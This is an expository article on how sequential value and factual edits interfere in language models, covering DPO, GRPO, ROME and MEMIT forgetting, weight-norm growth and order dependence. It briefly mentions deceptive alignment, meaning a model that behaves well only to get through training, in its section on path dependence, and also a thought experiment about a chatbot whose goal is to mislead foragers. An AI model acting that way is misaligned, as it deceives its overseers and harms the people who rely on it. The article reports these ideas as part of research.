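# Sequential value edits to language models: interference, order dependence and stability

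## What a value edit is and how a sequence of them can go wrong

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A value edit is a deliberate change to a trained model's weights, intended to alter what the model favours, refuses or judges right. Developers usually make more than one. They train a model to be helpful, then to decline dangerous requests, then perhaps correct a political slant that appeared earlier, and each round starts from the model the previous round produced.

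Research on factual edits gives reason to worry about sequences of value edits. A factual edit changes a model's weights to alter one stored fact, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Researchers have found that long sequences of these edits can overwrite one another and damage the model's general ability. It is much less clear whether sequences of value edits do the same, partly because a sequence can go wrong in several ways and a test that detects one can miss another.

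### How developers change a model

A language model processes text in layers. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes two alternating kinds: attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Much of the computation in a layer consists of multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix of weights to produce another vector. Pre-training sets these weights by having the model predict the next word across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning is any training after that, and most value edits are one of three kinds of fine-tuning.

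Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on examples of the desired output, raising the probability of each one word by word. It requires only that someone write or choose good answers.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Write π for the model in training and π_ref for a frozen reference copy. DPO computes

h = log [π(preferred) / π(rejected)] − log [π_ref(preferred) / π_ref(rejected)]

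and minimises −log σ(βh), where σ is the S-shaped logistic function and β sets how strongly the reference restrains the model. The preferred answer thus becomes relatively more likely than it was under the reference. In a sequence the choice of reference matters. Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, took as the reference for each stage the model with which that stage began, as is common practice. The second stage then has a restraint on how far it moves from the first stage's model, and none on how far it moves from the original.

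Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had the model produce eight answers to each prompt, scored them, subtracted the group's mean score from each and divided by the standard deviation. Training then makes answers that scored above the mean more likely and those below it less likely. If all eight score the same, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. An earlier stage that makes the model give nearly the same answer every time can therefore leave a later GRPO stage with little to learn from.

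Any of the three can use LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a pair of thin matrices for each one. The layer adds the product of each pair to the corresponding frozen matrix. Bhandari and colleagues attached such pairs to seven matrices in every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with about eight billion weights. The pairs contained 84 million trainable weights, roughly 1% of the model.

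Direct weight editing works differently. The essay *How model editing could help with the alignment problem* explains the idea behind its main family of methods. A layer receives a vector that stands for a subject, such as the Eiffel Tower, and returns a vector that makes "Paris" the likely next word. The layer uses the incoming vector, called the key, to recognise what the text is about. An editor picks the layer, works out which output would produce "Rome" instead, and calculates a weight change that makes the layer return that output for that key. When the essay appeared, researchers had applied such methods almost entirely to facts, and a survey of the field listed opinions, beliefs and personality as unexplored targets.

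### How researchers measure a value

Researchers infer a model's values from its behaviour because nobody can read them off the weights. One way is to ask the model survey questions. Liu and colleagues took multiple-choice questions from American opinion polls and kept those on which two groups' majority answers differ, which left 200 questions for comparing Democrats with Republicans. Their agreement score is the number of the model's answers that match one group divided by the number that match either, so 0.5 means no lean. Moral questions can be used in the same way, with the model giving a judgement instead of an opinion. To test refusals, researchers send requests that the model ought to decline and count how often it does.

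A third measure, the preference margin, uses pairs of answers ranked by people. It is the quantity βh from the DPO formula, with the original model as the fixed reference at every stage. A margin of zero means that training has not changed the gap between the preferred and rejected answers, and a positive margin means that training has shifted the gap in favor of the preferred answer. Bhandari and colleagues report the average margin and the share of pairs with a positive margin. They scored existing answers and did not generate new ones, so a high harmlessness margin in their work does not establish that the model would refuse a harmful request.

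Each measure can mislead. Before any fine-tuning, the models that Liu and colleagues tested chose the first option on at least 94.9% of questions, regardless of content. Those answers reflected a response habit rather than an opinion, and the researchers rightly excluded them from their analysis. Two measures of the same value can also move in opposite directions. In one of the sequences that Bhandari and colleagues ran, the average margin for helpfulness doubled after training on harmlessness, while the share of pairs with a positive margin dropped from 67.3% to 57.4%. A few large gains can raise the average even when the margins of many other pairs fall. Whether the model "forgot" helpfulness therefore depends on which measure is used, although the share better shows how widely the loss spread.

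### Why developers edit in steps

Developers alter a finished model instead of training a new one because altering it takes much less computation. Türkoğlu gives figures for InstructGPT, an early assistant that OpenAI built from GPT-3. Pre-training took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, a unit of total computation. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which changed the model's behaviour, took 4.9 and 60, together less than 2% of the pre-training figure.

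Developers can make the edits in steps or jointly, which means applying them all at once to the original model. According to Bhandari and colleagues, steps are more practical because the data for different objectives are collected separately, with different prompts and rules for annotators, and new data keep arriving after the model exists. To edit jointly, a developer would have to keep every old dataset and repeat every old edit whenever a new one was added. Some edits also depend on earlier ones. Liu and colleagues always began with SFT because it taught their models to reply with an option number, which the later stages required.

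Let M₀ be the original model and let Eₜ stand for the edit made at step t. A sequence is then

Mₜ = Eₜ(Mₜ₋₁)

so that after three edits the model is E₃(E₂(E₁(M₀))). *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) has the same recursion for factual edits. Each edit after the first acts on a model that its designers may never have tested it on. As *Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) points out, a single-edit test asks only whether an editor can rewrite one item in isolation. A sequence asks whether the editor is a reliable way to update a model in use, where small unintended changes add up and later edits can overwrite earlier ones. Joint editing, with the same edits and no sequence, supplies the baseline for judging how much of the damage the sequence itself caused.

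### Six things that can go wrong

Forgetting is the most familiar failure, in which a later edit weakens or removes the effect of an earlier one. Bhandari and colleagues trained a model first to prefer helpful answers and then harmless ones, and the margin for helpfulness fell from 0.731 to 0.228.

Interference is easy to mistake for forgetting. It means that the effect of two edits together differs from the sum of their separate effects. The same experiment shows how far apart the two can be. Helpfulness training alone raised the helpfulness margin by 0.731, and harmlessness training alone, on a fresh copy of the model, lowered it by 0.508. Those effects sum to 0.223, almost exactly the 0.228 that the sequence produced. So the model forgot most of its helpfulness training with next to no interference: harmlessness training simply costs that much helpfulness, whatever came before. On another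 dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the sums do not come out. Harmlessness training alone raised the harmlessness margin by 14.071 and helpfulness training alone raised it by 1.318, which makes 15.389. Both in sequence gave 16.930 with harmlessness first and 13.184 with helpfulness first. The first of these is interference that helped. (Each figure comes from one training run, so small gaps deserve little weight.)

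Those last two numbers also illustrate order dependence, in which the same edits in a different order produce a different model. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, found a starker case in edits to facts. Schessl erased facts about the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre from a small model, in both orders, and then tested it on the Colosseum, which neither edit had targeted. The error was 0.85 in one order and 6.50 in the other, on a logarithmic scale where higher means that the model assigns the right answer a lower probability.

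Editing is path dependent when the final model depends on how it was reached, including the order, timing and method of its edits. Order dependence is one case of this. Liu and colleagues compared training with SFT, then DPO, then GRPO against training with SFT, then GRPO, then DPO. Llama-3.1-8B's lean on party questions exceeded the lean of its training data by an average of 17.3 percentage points when DPO came last and 0.2 when GRPO came last. They interpret this as an effect of order, but the earlier stages used balanced data and only the last stage used lopsided data, so the swap also changed which method taught the lopsided opinions. The result is therefore good evidence of path dependence but weaker evidence of order dependence in the strict sense.

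Capability erosion is the unintended loss of general abilities, such as reasoning or language understanding, as a result of editing. The standard example in value training is called the "alignment tax". Türkoğlu reports that reinforcement learning from human preferences lowered InstructGPT's scores on some public language tests. Mixing pre-training updates back in reduced the losses, but some remained, including in translation.

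The hardest problem to notice is hidden history, a difference between two models that current tests do not show but that changes how they respond to the next edit. Liu and colleagues produced Llama models that all had near-neutral agreement scores, between 0.4 and 0.6, after three stages of training. Some had leaned Republican after the first stage and others Democratic. When the researchers then fine-tuned the models on the opposing group's answers, 84% of the relevant answers flipped in those that had first leaned Republican, compared with 26% in those that had first leaned Democratic.

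### "Path dependence" in alignment writing

The term "path dependence" entered discussions of AI alignment in 2022. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, a talk transcript on the AI Alignment Forum, evhub (2022) asked how likely training is to produce a model that behaves well only to get through training. The answer seemed to depend on how training selects among models that perform equally well. If path dependence is high, different training runs can produce very different models, and predicting the result requires following the course of training. If it is low, similar training processes converge on essentially the same simple solution, whatever happened early on.

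Other writers on the forum soon defined the term generally as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training, and described its implications for safety. A check halfway through training remains informative about the finished model, and an early intervention can last, if early features persist but not if late training erases them.

The evidence at the time was mixed on whether training is path-dependent. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites repeated fine-tunings of BERT, an older language model, on identical data, which sometimes generalised in quite different ways. As evidence against path dependence, it cites "grokking", where a network does badly on an arithmetic task for a long time and then settles on the exact algorithm. The speaker leaned slightly towards low path dependence. *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* considers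 only fine-tuning, and counts a process as path-independent if it reaches roughly the same outcome regardless of data order and random initialisation. It conjectures that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pre-training stopped well short of convergence, as it had for BERT and, the author supposed, for the largest models.

The details that might matter in that debate are accidental, such as the random seed or how the examples are shuffled. A sequence of value edits also involves deliberate choices, such as training harmlessness before helpfulness or using DPO last. The result could be much the same for any random seed and still depend heavily on those choices, so evidence on the forum's question does not settle the question about value edits.

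### Two edits worked through

The smallest possible case already contains most of these failures. Suppose a layer has one output and two weights, and starts at W = (0, 0). It responds to a key k with the number W·k, the product of the first entries plus the product of the second. Edit 1 wants output 1 on the key (1, 0). Edit 2 wants output 0 on the key (0.6, 0.8). Both keys have length 1, and each edit makes the smallest change to W that meets its own target:

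new W = W + (target − W·k) k

Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, also makes exactly this smallest change when it trains a linear model to convergence on a task that many settings of the weights would satisfy. *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) starts from this fact.

The output on the first key, (1, 0), is 0 and should be 1, so edit 1 changes W to (1, 0). The second key now gives 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, but edit 2 requires it to give 0. The smallest correction subtracts 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48) from W, leaving W = (0.64, −0.48). The second key then gives 0, but the output on the first key has fallen from 1 to 0.64, which is forgetting.

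If edit 2 comes first, it changes nothing, because the untouched layer already outputs 0 on its key. Edit 1 then moves W to (1, 0), which raises the output on the second key to 0.6. The final layer is different from the one produced by the first order, and the error is now on the second key. Joint editing uses the smallest W that meets both targets. The first target requires the first weight to be 1. The second target then requires 0.6 + 0.8w = 0, where w is the second weight, so w = −0.75.

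| Procedure | Final weights | Output on (1, 0), target 1 | Output on (0.6, 0.8), target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit 1, then edit 2 | (0.64, −0.48) | 0.64 | 0 |
| Edit 2, then edit 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 |
| Joint editing | (1, −0.75) | 1 | 0 |

The joint result shows that the two targets are compatible and that a layer with only two weights can meet both. Each sequence fails because its second edit has no term to preserve what the first one achieved.

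The second edit's effect on the first depends on how much their keys overlap. Let c be the product k₁·k₂, here 0.6, and let t₁ and t₂ be the two targets. Starting from zero weights, the second edit shifts the first edit's output by c(t₂ − ct₁), which in the example is 0.6 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.36. If the keys are at right angles, c is 0 and the output doesn't shift. If they point the same way, c is 1 and the output doesn't shift as long as the targets agree. Evron and colleagues prove a general version for tasks with many examples. They show that the second of two compatible tasks leaves the first intact, whatever the targets, exactly when every angle between their inputs is either zero or a right angle. After a single pass over both tasks, intermediate angles can cause the most forgetting, and the angle in the example is about 53 degrees.

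Hidden history also appears if one tests only the first key. The layers (1, 0) and (1, −0.75) both give 1 on that key. After edit 2, the first layer's output on it drops to 0.64, while the second's stays at 1 because that layer already met edit 2's target. The layers' weights differed before the edit, but in a direction that does not affect the output on the first key.

### The argument from facts to values

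Sequential factual edits degrade a model, and value edits make the same kind of weight change, so by analogy sequential value edits should degrade it too. The worked example gives this argument some support, because its arithmetic is the same whether a key stands for the Eiffel Tower or for a request to pick a lock. However, the argument relies on several premises that need evidence.

Some of the damage from sequential editing comes from the editing method, not from the sequence itself. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) reports that AlphaEdit, an editor built to protect unrelated knowledge, reduced a seven-billion-weight model to guessing on a standard knowledge test after 1,000 edits. But *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) presents a sequential method that gives exactly the same result as making the edits jointly and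 keeps the model usable for tens of thousands of edits. This method requires the target each edit sets for the layer to stay fixed throughout the sequence, which can be ensured by computing it from the original weights. That requirement is awkward for value edits, because developers who run DPO in stages usually take the reference from the latest model, and GRPO trains on answers that the latest model produces.

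The phrase "the same kind of weight change" also covers quite different procedures. A direct factual edit solves for one output on one key, while a round of LoRA training adjusts matrices in every layer over thousands of examples. The formula for forgetting depends on overlap between keys, and it is an empirical question whether a value such as harmlessness has anything like a key, and how far that key overlaps with those of other values. A disposition that applies in many situations might interfere with more of its neighbours than a fact about one building does, or it might equally share a direction with them, so that compatible edits reinforce one another. Facts and goals may also be separable inside a model. The essay on model editing and alignment imagines a chatbot from which developers have erased every fact about poisonous mushrooms, and argues that if it had the goal of misleading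 foragers, it could still pursue that goal, for instance by promoting the health benefits of wild fungi. This is a thought experiment, but it is a reason not to assume that what holds for one sort of edit holds for the other.

Value editing has also been tested over far fewer steps than factual editing. The collapses seen in factual editing come after hundreds or thousands of edits, whereas the value experiments of Bhandari and colleagues have two stages and those of Liu and colleagues have at most three. A value stage is a much larger intervention than a change to one fact, but nobody has established how many factual edits it is equivalent to. Early evidence on whether value edits erode general capabilities is mixed. Liu and colleagues found that scores on general tasks did not change systematically with the mix of opinions in the training data, although post-training itself could change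 them. This suggests that the content of a value edit may matter less to general ability than the amount and method of training.

Finally, the analogy holds only if forgetting is a fault. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025), a mathematical study of learning tasks in sequence, assumes that one set of weights can satisfy every task, partly to exclude cases in which a new task contradicts an old one and forgetting is beneficial. Such contradictions are common in value edits. For example, a developer who decides that the last edit made a model refuse too much wants the next one to partly undo it, but a test of retention would record that success as damage.

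## Why accumulated factual edits damage a model

Forgetting an earlier edit is a fault, at least when the edits are factual. Tests usually give each edit a different subject, so no edit contradicts another and a good enough editing method could keep them all. But models do lose earlier edits, and some have ended up repeating a single word. Whether to expect the same of value edits depends on what causes the damage. To find the cause, we can start with the arithmetic of the editing methods.

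### How an editor rewrites a fact

Most of the evidence comes from locate-then-edit methods, the main family of direct weight editors. The feed-forward part of a layer has two weight matrices. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* describes the usual view, in which the first matrix computes a key k from the text so far, and the second, W, multiplies k to give a value v, the vector that the layer passes on. On this view, W stores facts, and the model looks one up by computing Wk = v.

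Researchers use causal tracing to find the right layer to edit. They corrupt the input until the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restore its internal states one at a time to see which ones bring that answer back. In ordinary language models, the trace points to early and middle layers, at the last word of the subject.

Suppose we want a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The editor records the key k at the last token of "Eiffel Tower" and averages it over several copies of the prompt with random text added, so that the edit does not depend on one wording. It then uses gradient descent to find the target value v, the output that makes the model continue with "Rome", without changing any weights. Finally, it changes the weight matrix W so that W returns v for k.

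ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this with one formula:

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The residual, v − Wk, is the gap between the value the edit needs and the value the layer gives now. kᵀ is the key written as a row instead of a column. C is the average of kkᵀ over keys from a large sample of ordinary text, a square table of how heavily such text uses each direction in which a key can point, and C⁻¹ is its inverse. The new W returns exactly v for k, because multiplying the fraction by k gives 1. Any other key k′ picks up a share of the same residual:

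share = kᵀC⁻¹k′ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Without C, and with keys of length 1, this share is simply the overlap c from the two-edit example.

C protects ordinary inputs. Suppose keys have two entries and ordinary text uses the first far more than the second, so that C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An edit on the key (1, 1) that ignored C would give half its residual to the common key (1, 0) and half to the rare key (0, 1). With C, the common key gets 0.2 and the rare key 0.8. The edit still leaks, but mostly onto rare inputs. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, measured the benefit on LLaDA-8B, a model that fills in hidden words anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. Edits succeeded 97.2% of the time both without C and with a C computed from ordinary text, but the model kept its top answer on 88.0% of unrelated prompts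 with C, against 83.4% without.

This protection would hinder many value edits. For example, making a model franker in everyday conversation means changing its responses to ordinary inputs, which C is meant to prevent.

MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), from the same group, makes many edits at once. Put their keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K and their target values as the columns of V. MEMIT looks for the change Δ that minimises

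‖(W + Δ)K − V‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

The first term measures how far the new facts miss their targets. K₀ holds keys from ordinary text, so the second term penalises any change in what the layer returns for them, and λ sets how much that counts. The solution is

Δ = R Kᵀ (C + K Kᵀ)⁻¹

where R = V − WK holds the residuals and C = λK₀K₀ᵀ is the same table of ordinary keys as in ROME, as a weighted sum instead of an average. K Kᵀ is the corresponding table for the new keys. Because MEMIT balances two aims, it does not hit its targets exactly. A single edit moves the output only s/(1 + s) of the way, where s = kᵀC⁻¹k. MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, whereas ROME changes one.

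When MEMIT makes its edits jointly, K contains all of them and the solution accounts for each. When edits are made one at a time, K contains only the newest edit, and C still describes only ordinary text. As in the two-edit example, neither formula has a term to preserve earlier edits. Some later editors add the missing terms and keep working through far longer sequences of edits.

### Gradual, then catastrophic forgetting

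Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, documented what happens as such edits accumulate in two older open models, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-J (6 billion). The edits came from CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for a model to adopt. For ROME, they drew four random samples of 1,000 edits and made the edits one at a time. For MEMIT, they made 2,000 edits to GPT-J. An edit counted as successful if the new answer became more probable than the old one. About every ten edits, they checked how many earlier edits the model had lost and how well it did on four language tasks, such as telling a positive film review from a negative one.

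With ROME, nearly every new edit succeeded at first, but the model's answers about neighbouring subjects steadily worsened, a slowly growing share of earlier edits disappeared and task scores slowly fell. This gradual forgetting gave way to catastrophic forgetting after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the sample. The model lost almost all its earlier edits at once, could no longer do the tasks, and new edits began to fail. The gradual phase lasted longer with MEMIT. On GPT-J, the abrupt phase began after about 1,400 edits, and the model forgot roughly a third as many edits as it did with ROME. GPT-J also kept its task scores under MEMIT, but GPT2-XL lost the ability to recognise paraphrases long before its collapse.

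The study's fine-tuning baseline is relevant to value edits because most of them are fine-tuning of some kind. The researchers fine-tuned the layer that ROME edits, one fact at a time, and capped how far the weights could move. Without the cap, the model degraded immediately. With it, every new edit succeeded and the model did not collapse abruptly, but it retained only a handful of earlier edits at any time. Developers do not instil values by repeatedly training one layer on one sentence, so the rate of loss may not carry over, but the result shows that severe forgetting can occur without a collapse.

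Gupta and colleagues then tested whether accumulated edits had caused the collapses. They took the edits at which ROME's models had collapsed and applied each one to an unedited model. The model still collapsed, and its weights moved about 400 times as far as in a normal edit. They called such edits "disabling edits". With MEMIT, an edit that broke the model late in a sequence did not break it when made first, so MEMIT's collapse, unlike ROME's, depended on the earlier edits.

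### The flaw in ROME's code

A few months later came an explanation for the disabling edits. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code did not match the published formula. The formula uses the averaged key k throughout. The code used k in some places and, in others, the key from the bare prompt, here written k°:

change = (v − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

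With a single key, the denominator is always positive and grows with the size of the key. With two different keys, it can come close to zero, which makes the change very large. For example, if C is left out, k = (1, 0) and k° = (0.01, 1) give a denominator of 0.01, so the change is 100 times the size of the residual. The edit still works for the bare prompt, since the new matrix returns v for k°. This helps explain how an edit could pass its own test and still severely damage the model.

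The researchers corrected the code and tested 5,000 CounterFact edits on GPT-J, first applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model and then applying them all in sequence to one copy. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model preferred the intended answer.

| Version | What the test covers | Edits made separately | Edits made in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME as released | The edited fact | 99.9 | 62.4 |
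| ROME as released | Facts about neighbouring subjects | 75.8 | 52.1 |
| Corrected ROME | The edited fact | 99.7 | 97.9 |
| Corrected ROME | Facts about neighbouring subjects | 80.6 | 59.5 |

Each test compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, so guessing would score about 50. With the original code, the edited model scored close to chance on every test. With the corrected code, it kept nearly all its edits, but its score on neighbouring facts still fell about two-thirds of the way to chance. Its performance on general tasks also declined after many edits, which the researchers regard as a limitation of ROME itself.

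A programming error therefore caused part of what looked like a general effect of sequential editing. An early draft of *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks* (2026) described compounding damage as a general property of weight editors, but the published version limits the claim to ROME. ROME lost all its edits within 25 steps on GPT2-XL, while MEMIT on GPT-J lost none at any recorded checkpoint. Such a rapid collapse looks more like the result of a disabling edit than of slow accumulation.

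### Weights that keep growing

The simplest possible explanation for the damage that remains after the correction is the size of the accumulated change. A matrix's size can be measured by its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* bounds how fast the norm can grow when an editor doesn't account for past edits. A single MEMIT-style change has a norm of at most r/(2√m), where r is the largest residual and m measures how much ordinary text uses its least-used key direction. After t edits, the norm of the total change is at most t times that, so it grows at most in proportion to the number of edits.

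*Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025) reports that, in tests of up to 10,000 edits on Llama3-8B, MEMIT increased the norms of the edited matrices to more than ten times their original values, while matrices in the layers before and after did not change. Every edit increased the norm. Edits don't have to do this, and in the two-edit example the second edit reduced it. The norm probably kept growing because a real matrix has millions of entries, so a new change is almost at right angles to the existing weights, and adding a change at right angles always increases the norm.

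Gupta and colleagues suggest that growth does harm because a model's layers adapt to one another during training, and each depends on recognisable signals from the one before. If an editor keeps changing only one layer, the later layers eventually cannot use its output.

Weight growth may also reinforce itself. The ceiling above assumes that residuals stay below some fixed size, but a residual is v − Wk, so it can grow with W. Larger weights then require larger corrections, which increase the weights further. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* notes that its assumption can fail in this way near collapse. Such a loop would turn steady drift into a sudden breakdown, and would fit the finding that MEMIT's collapse depends on its history.

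Limiting the growth of the norm reduces the damage, which suggests that the growth is partly a cause. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) reports that controlling the norm delayed degradation more than fourfold on average. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, shrank each update and preserved over 70% of general abilities. Neither intervention fully isolates the effect of size, since a smaller update also disturbs other facts less.

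On GPT2-XL, Xu and colleagues found that the sum of the absolute weights in the edited layer rose by 317% with ROME and 61% with MEMIT, while fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27% in the layers they checked. However, *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that fine-tuning also increases a matrix's norm when researchers apply it repeatedly in one place. The problem seems to come from concentrating many changes in a few matrices. Value training usually spreads its changes over every layer, so of the problems seen with factual edits, runaway growth is probably the least likely to carry over to it.

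### A stretched matrix

*Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the damage to a change in the edited matrix's condition number, which the matrix's overall size does not measure. A matrix generally stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and the condition number is the largest divided by the smallest.

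Their argument starts with a key k that is unrelated to the edits and for which W returns v. If an edit changes W slightly, k would have to move for the new matrix to return the same v. Matrix perturbation theory puts an upper limit on how far, and that limit rises with the condition number of W. The actual key stays fixed, so the distance it would have to move indicates how much the stored association has shifted. If earlier edits have raised the condition number, the next edit can therefore do more damage, even if it is no larger than the others.

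Ma and colleagues edited LLaMA-2 (7 billion weights) and tracked the largest singular value of the summed changes. With ROME, it was 7.25 after 10 edits, 15.62 after 100 and 57.61 after 200. With MEMIT, the corresponding values were 7.46, 23.39 and 935. The smallest singular value of the edited matrix hardly changed, so the condition number rose sharply. Scores on mathematics, summarisation, question answering and inference stayed fairly stable up to about 50 edits and fell noticeably beyond 100. Larger models degraded more. After 300 MEMIT edits, GPT2-XL's scores were largely unchanged, while those of LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 had fallen to nearly zero.

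The researchers then compressed the largest singular values of the accumulated change. After 100 MEMIT edits, the treated model performed almost as well as the unedited one, whereas the untreated model scored near zero. This is good evidence that excessive growth in a few directions causes much of the harm, but weaker evidence that the condition number in particular is responsible. The smallest singular value stayed the same, so the condition number changed only because the largest one did, and a matrix with one huge singular value also has a huge norm. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of the condition number from that of the norm.

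### Noise, and edits that crowd together

Other researchers describe the problem as noise. Xu and colleagues argue that each edit makes unintended changes along with the intended one, and that these add up. They compared the values that models recalled for 200 ordinary task prompts before and after editing. After unrestrained editing, a straight line on a two-dimensional plot could largely separate the two sets. When the researchers removed part of the update, the sets moved closer together again. Cao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *On the Superimposed Noise Accumulation Problem in Sequential Knowledge Editing*, looked at the edited facts themselves and found that the model's output strayed further from its targets as edits accumulated. They attribute this to irrelevant knowledge becoming active and to conflicts within that activated knowledge.

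Under ROME's formula, when the layer receives an early edit's key after later edits, it returns v plus a share of every later residual. These added shares are the noise. How fast the noise grows depends on whether the shares point in the same direction, which can matter more than the size of each one. Guo and colleagues measured an average share of 0.03 on prompts about neighbouring subjects. As a rough calculation, if 1,000 later edits each added that share in a random direction, the shares would mostly cancel and leave noise about as large as one typical residual. If they all pointed in the same direction, the noise would be about 30 times as large.

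There is some evidence that successive edits change the same weights in the same direction. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modality-Decoupled Online Recursive Editing*, made ten successive edits to BLIP2-OPT, a model that handles images and text, and recorded which weights each edit changed most. The early edits changed different weights. Later edits repeatedly changed the same small group, which the researchers call an "edit core", mostly in the same direction rather than cancelling out. The overlap remained between edits far apart in the sequence, and earlier edits faded. But Li and colleagues used MEND, an editor in which a second network learns to turn training signals into weight changes, and MEND is known to fail after very few edits. ROME and MEMIT may not concentrate their edits to the same degree.

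### Distortion in weak directions

The table C determines which inputs trigger an edit, but the layer's output then always moves in the direction of the residual, regardless of C. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) base a theory on that output in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*.

They collect a layer's output vectors for n inputs and find the principal directions, a set of directions at right angles to one another, ranked by how much the vectors vary along each. Along direction i the typical strength of the signal is σᵢ/√n, where σᵢ is a singular value of the collected outputs. If an edit moves the output by cᵢ along that direction, its relative distortion is

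Rᵢ = √n |cᵢ| / σᵢ

The same push therefore distorts a weak direction far more than a strong one. In layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was about 128 million times the smallest. (A ratio that extreme is near the limit of 32-bit arithmetic, so some of the tail may be rounding error.)

In a sequence the pushes add up. If each edit pushes the output by a similar amount in the same sense along a weak direction, then after T edits

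R after T edits ≈ T × R after one edit

If each edit moves the output by 0.002, five edits produce a distortion as large as the signal itself in a direction where the typical signal is 0.01. In a direction where the typical signal is 10, it would take 5,000 edits.

This result assumes that the output has very weak directions, that each edit is small enough for a straight-line approximation to hold, and that the principal directions stay roughly where they are as editing proceeds. It also requires the pushes to line up, which Ren and colleagues present as the worst case. Their measurements support the first assumption, although five of the seven layers they list for Llama still had an effective dimension of 75 to 80% of the full number, so most of the space is in use. The second assumption held for single edits in many of the layers they checked. The third fails because the weak directions,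 which the theory is about, drifted rapidly, although the strong ones stayed fairly stable early in a sequence.

Real damage can be worse than the formula predicts, as the researchers conclude, but the theory does not establish this. Once a direction has turned, the effects of successive edits no longer simply add up along it, so the distortion there could grow either faster or more slowly than predicted.

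The link between distortion and behaviour is weaker still. A single edit often produced an R above 1 in many directions, but one ordinary edit rarely cripples a model, so a large R cannot be enough to cause failure. Ren and colleagues accept this and offer correlations instead. Median distortion and edit retention had a rank correlation of −0.86 for ROME and −0.96 for MEMIT, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. For AlphaEdit it was −0.20 and not statistically significant. Any two quantities that drift steadily over a sequence will correlate, so the strong figures do not show that distortion causes the loss. The researchers call their framework a falsifiable hypothesis. Their broader conclusion, that editing weights degrades a model largely regardless of the algorithm, is hard to reconcile with editors that remain usable after tens of thousands of edits.

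### Lost edits and lost abilities

These explanations concern two different failures. A model loses an earlier edit when W stops returning the right value for that edit's key, and it loses a general ability when W returns the wrong values for the many keys that ordinary text produces. C protects only against the second failure. Leakage between edits and crowding most directly explain lost edits, while the weak-direction theory mainly explains general damage. Overgrown weights cause both. Ma and colleagues found that after 200 ROME edits, the values the matrix returned for the first 100 differed greatly from those originally installed. Compressing the largest singular values brought the returned values back close to the originals.

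Either kind of damage, forgotten edits or changes to the rest of the model, can occur largely without the other. GPT-J forgot edits under MEMIT while its task scores held. Guo and colleagues found the opposite when they made 100 edits in sequence to a diffusion language model, using ROME's update with the same averaged key throughout. About 99% of the edits survived, but locality, the share of unrelated answers that stay unchanged, dropped to about 67% within ten edits and stood at about 73% after 100. *KLOD* (2026) reports a similar result over a much longer sequence, with about 90% of edits intact after 150,000 and locality down from over 85 to around 60. One plausible reason is that editing methods make the model highly confident in a new fact, whereas many of its other answers are only slightly more probable than the alternatives, so a little noise can change them. Testing only whether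 the edits had lasted would have shown almost nothing wrong in either of the last two experiments.

Reasoning can be more fragile than either measure suggests. Ren and colleagues edited a version of Llama trained to reason step by step. Its average accuracy on mathematics fell by 2.74 points after ten ROME edits and to almost zero after 100.

These results all concern single facts, and a value is much broader. In the closest comparison, Ma and colleagues also used ROME, but to change the definitions of concepts in LLaMA-2. Both the edits and the model's abilities deteriorated faster than with facts. After 100 concept edits, only 28% still held, and the reasoning score had fallen to 12, from 75 after 20 edits. The flaw in ROME's code may account for some of that. Even when an edit held, the model usually still treated the old examples as members of the redefined concept. If a value edit failed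 in the same way, the model would be able to state the new principle but not apply it.

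## Editors that keep account of earlier edits

ROME and MEMIT keep no record of earlier edits, but several newer editors do. Comparing the two kinds helps separate the damage caused by editing in sequence from the damage caused by editing itself.

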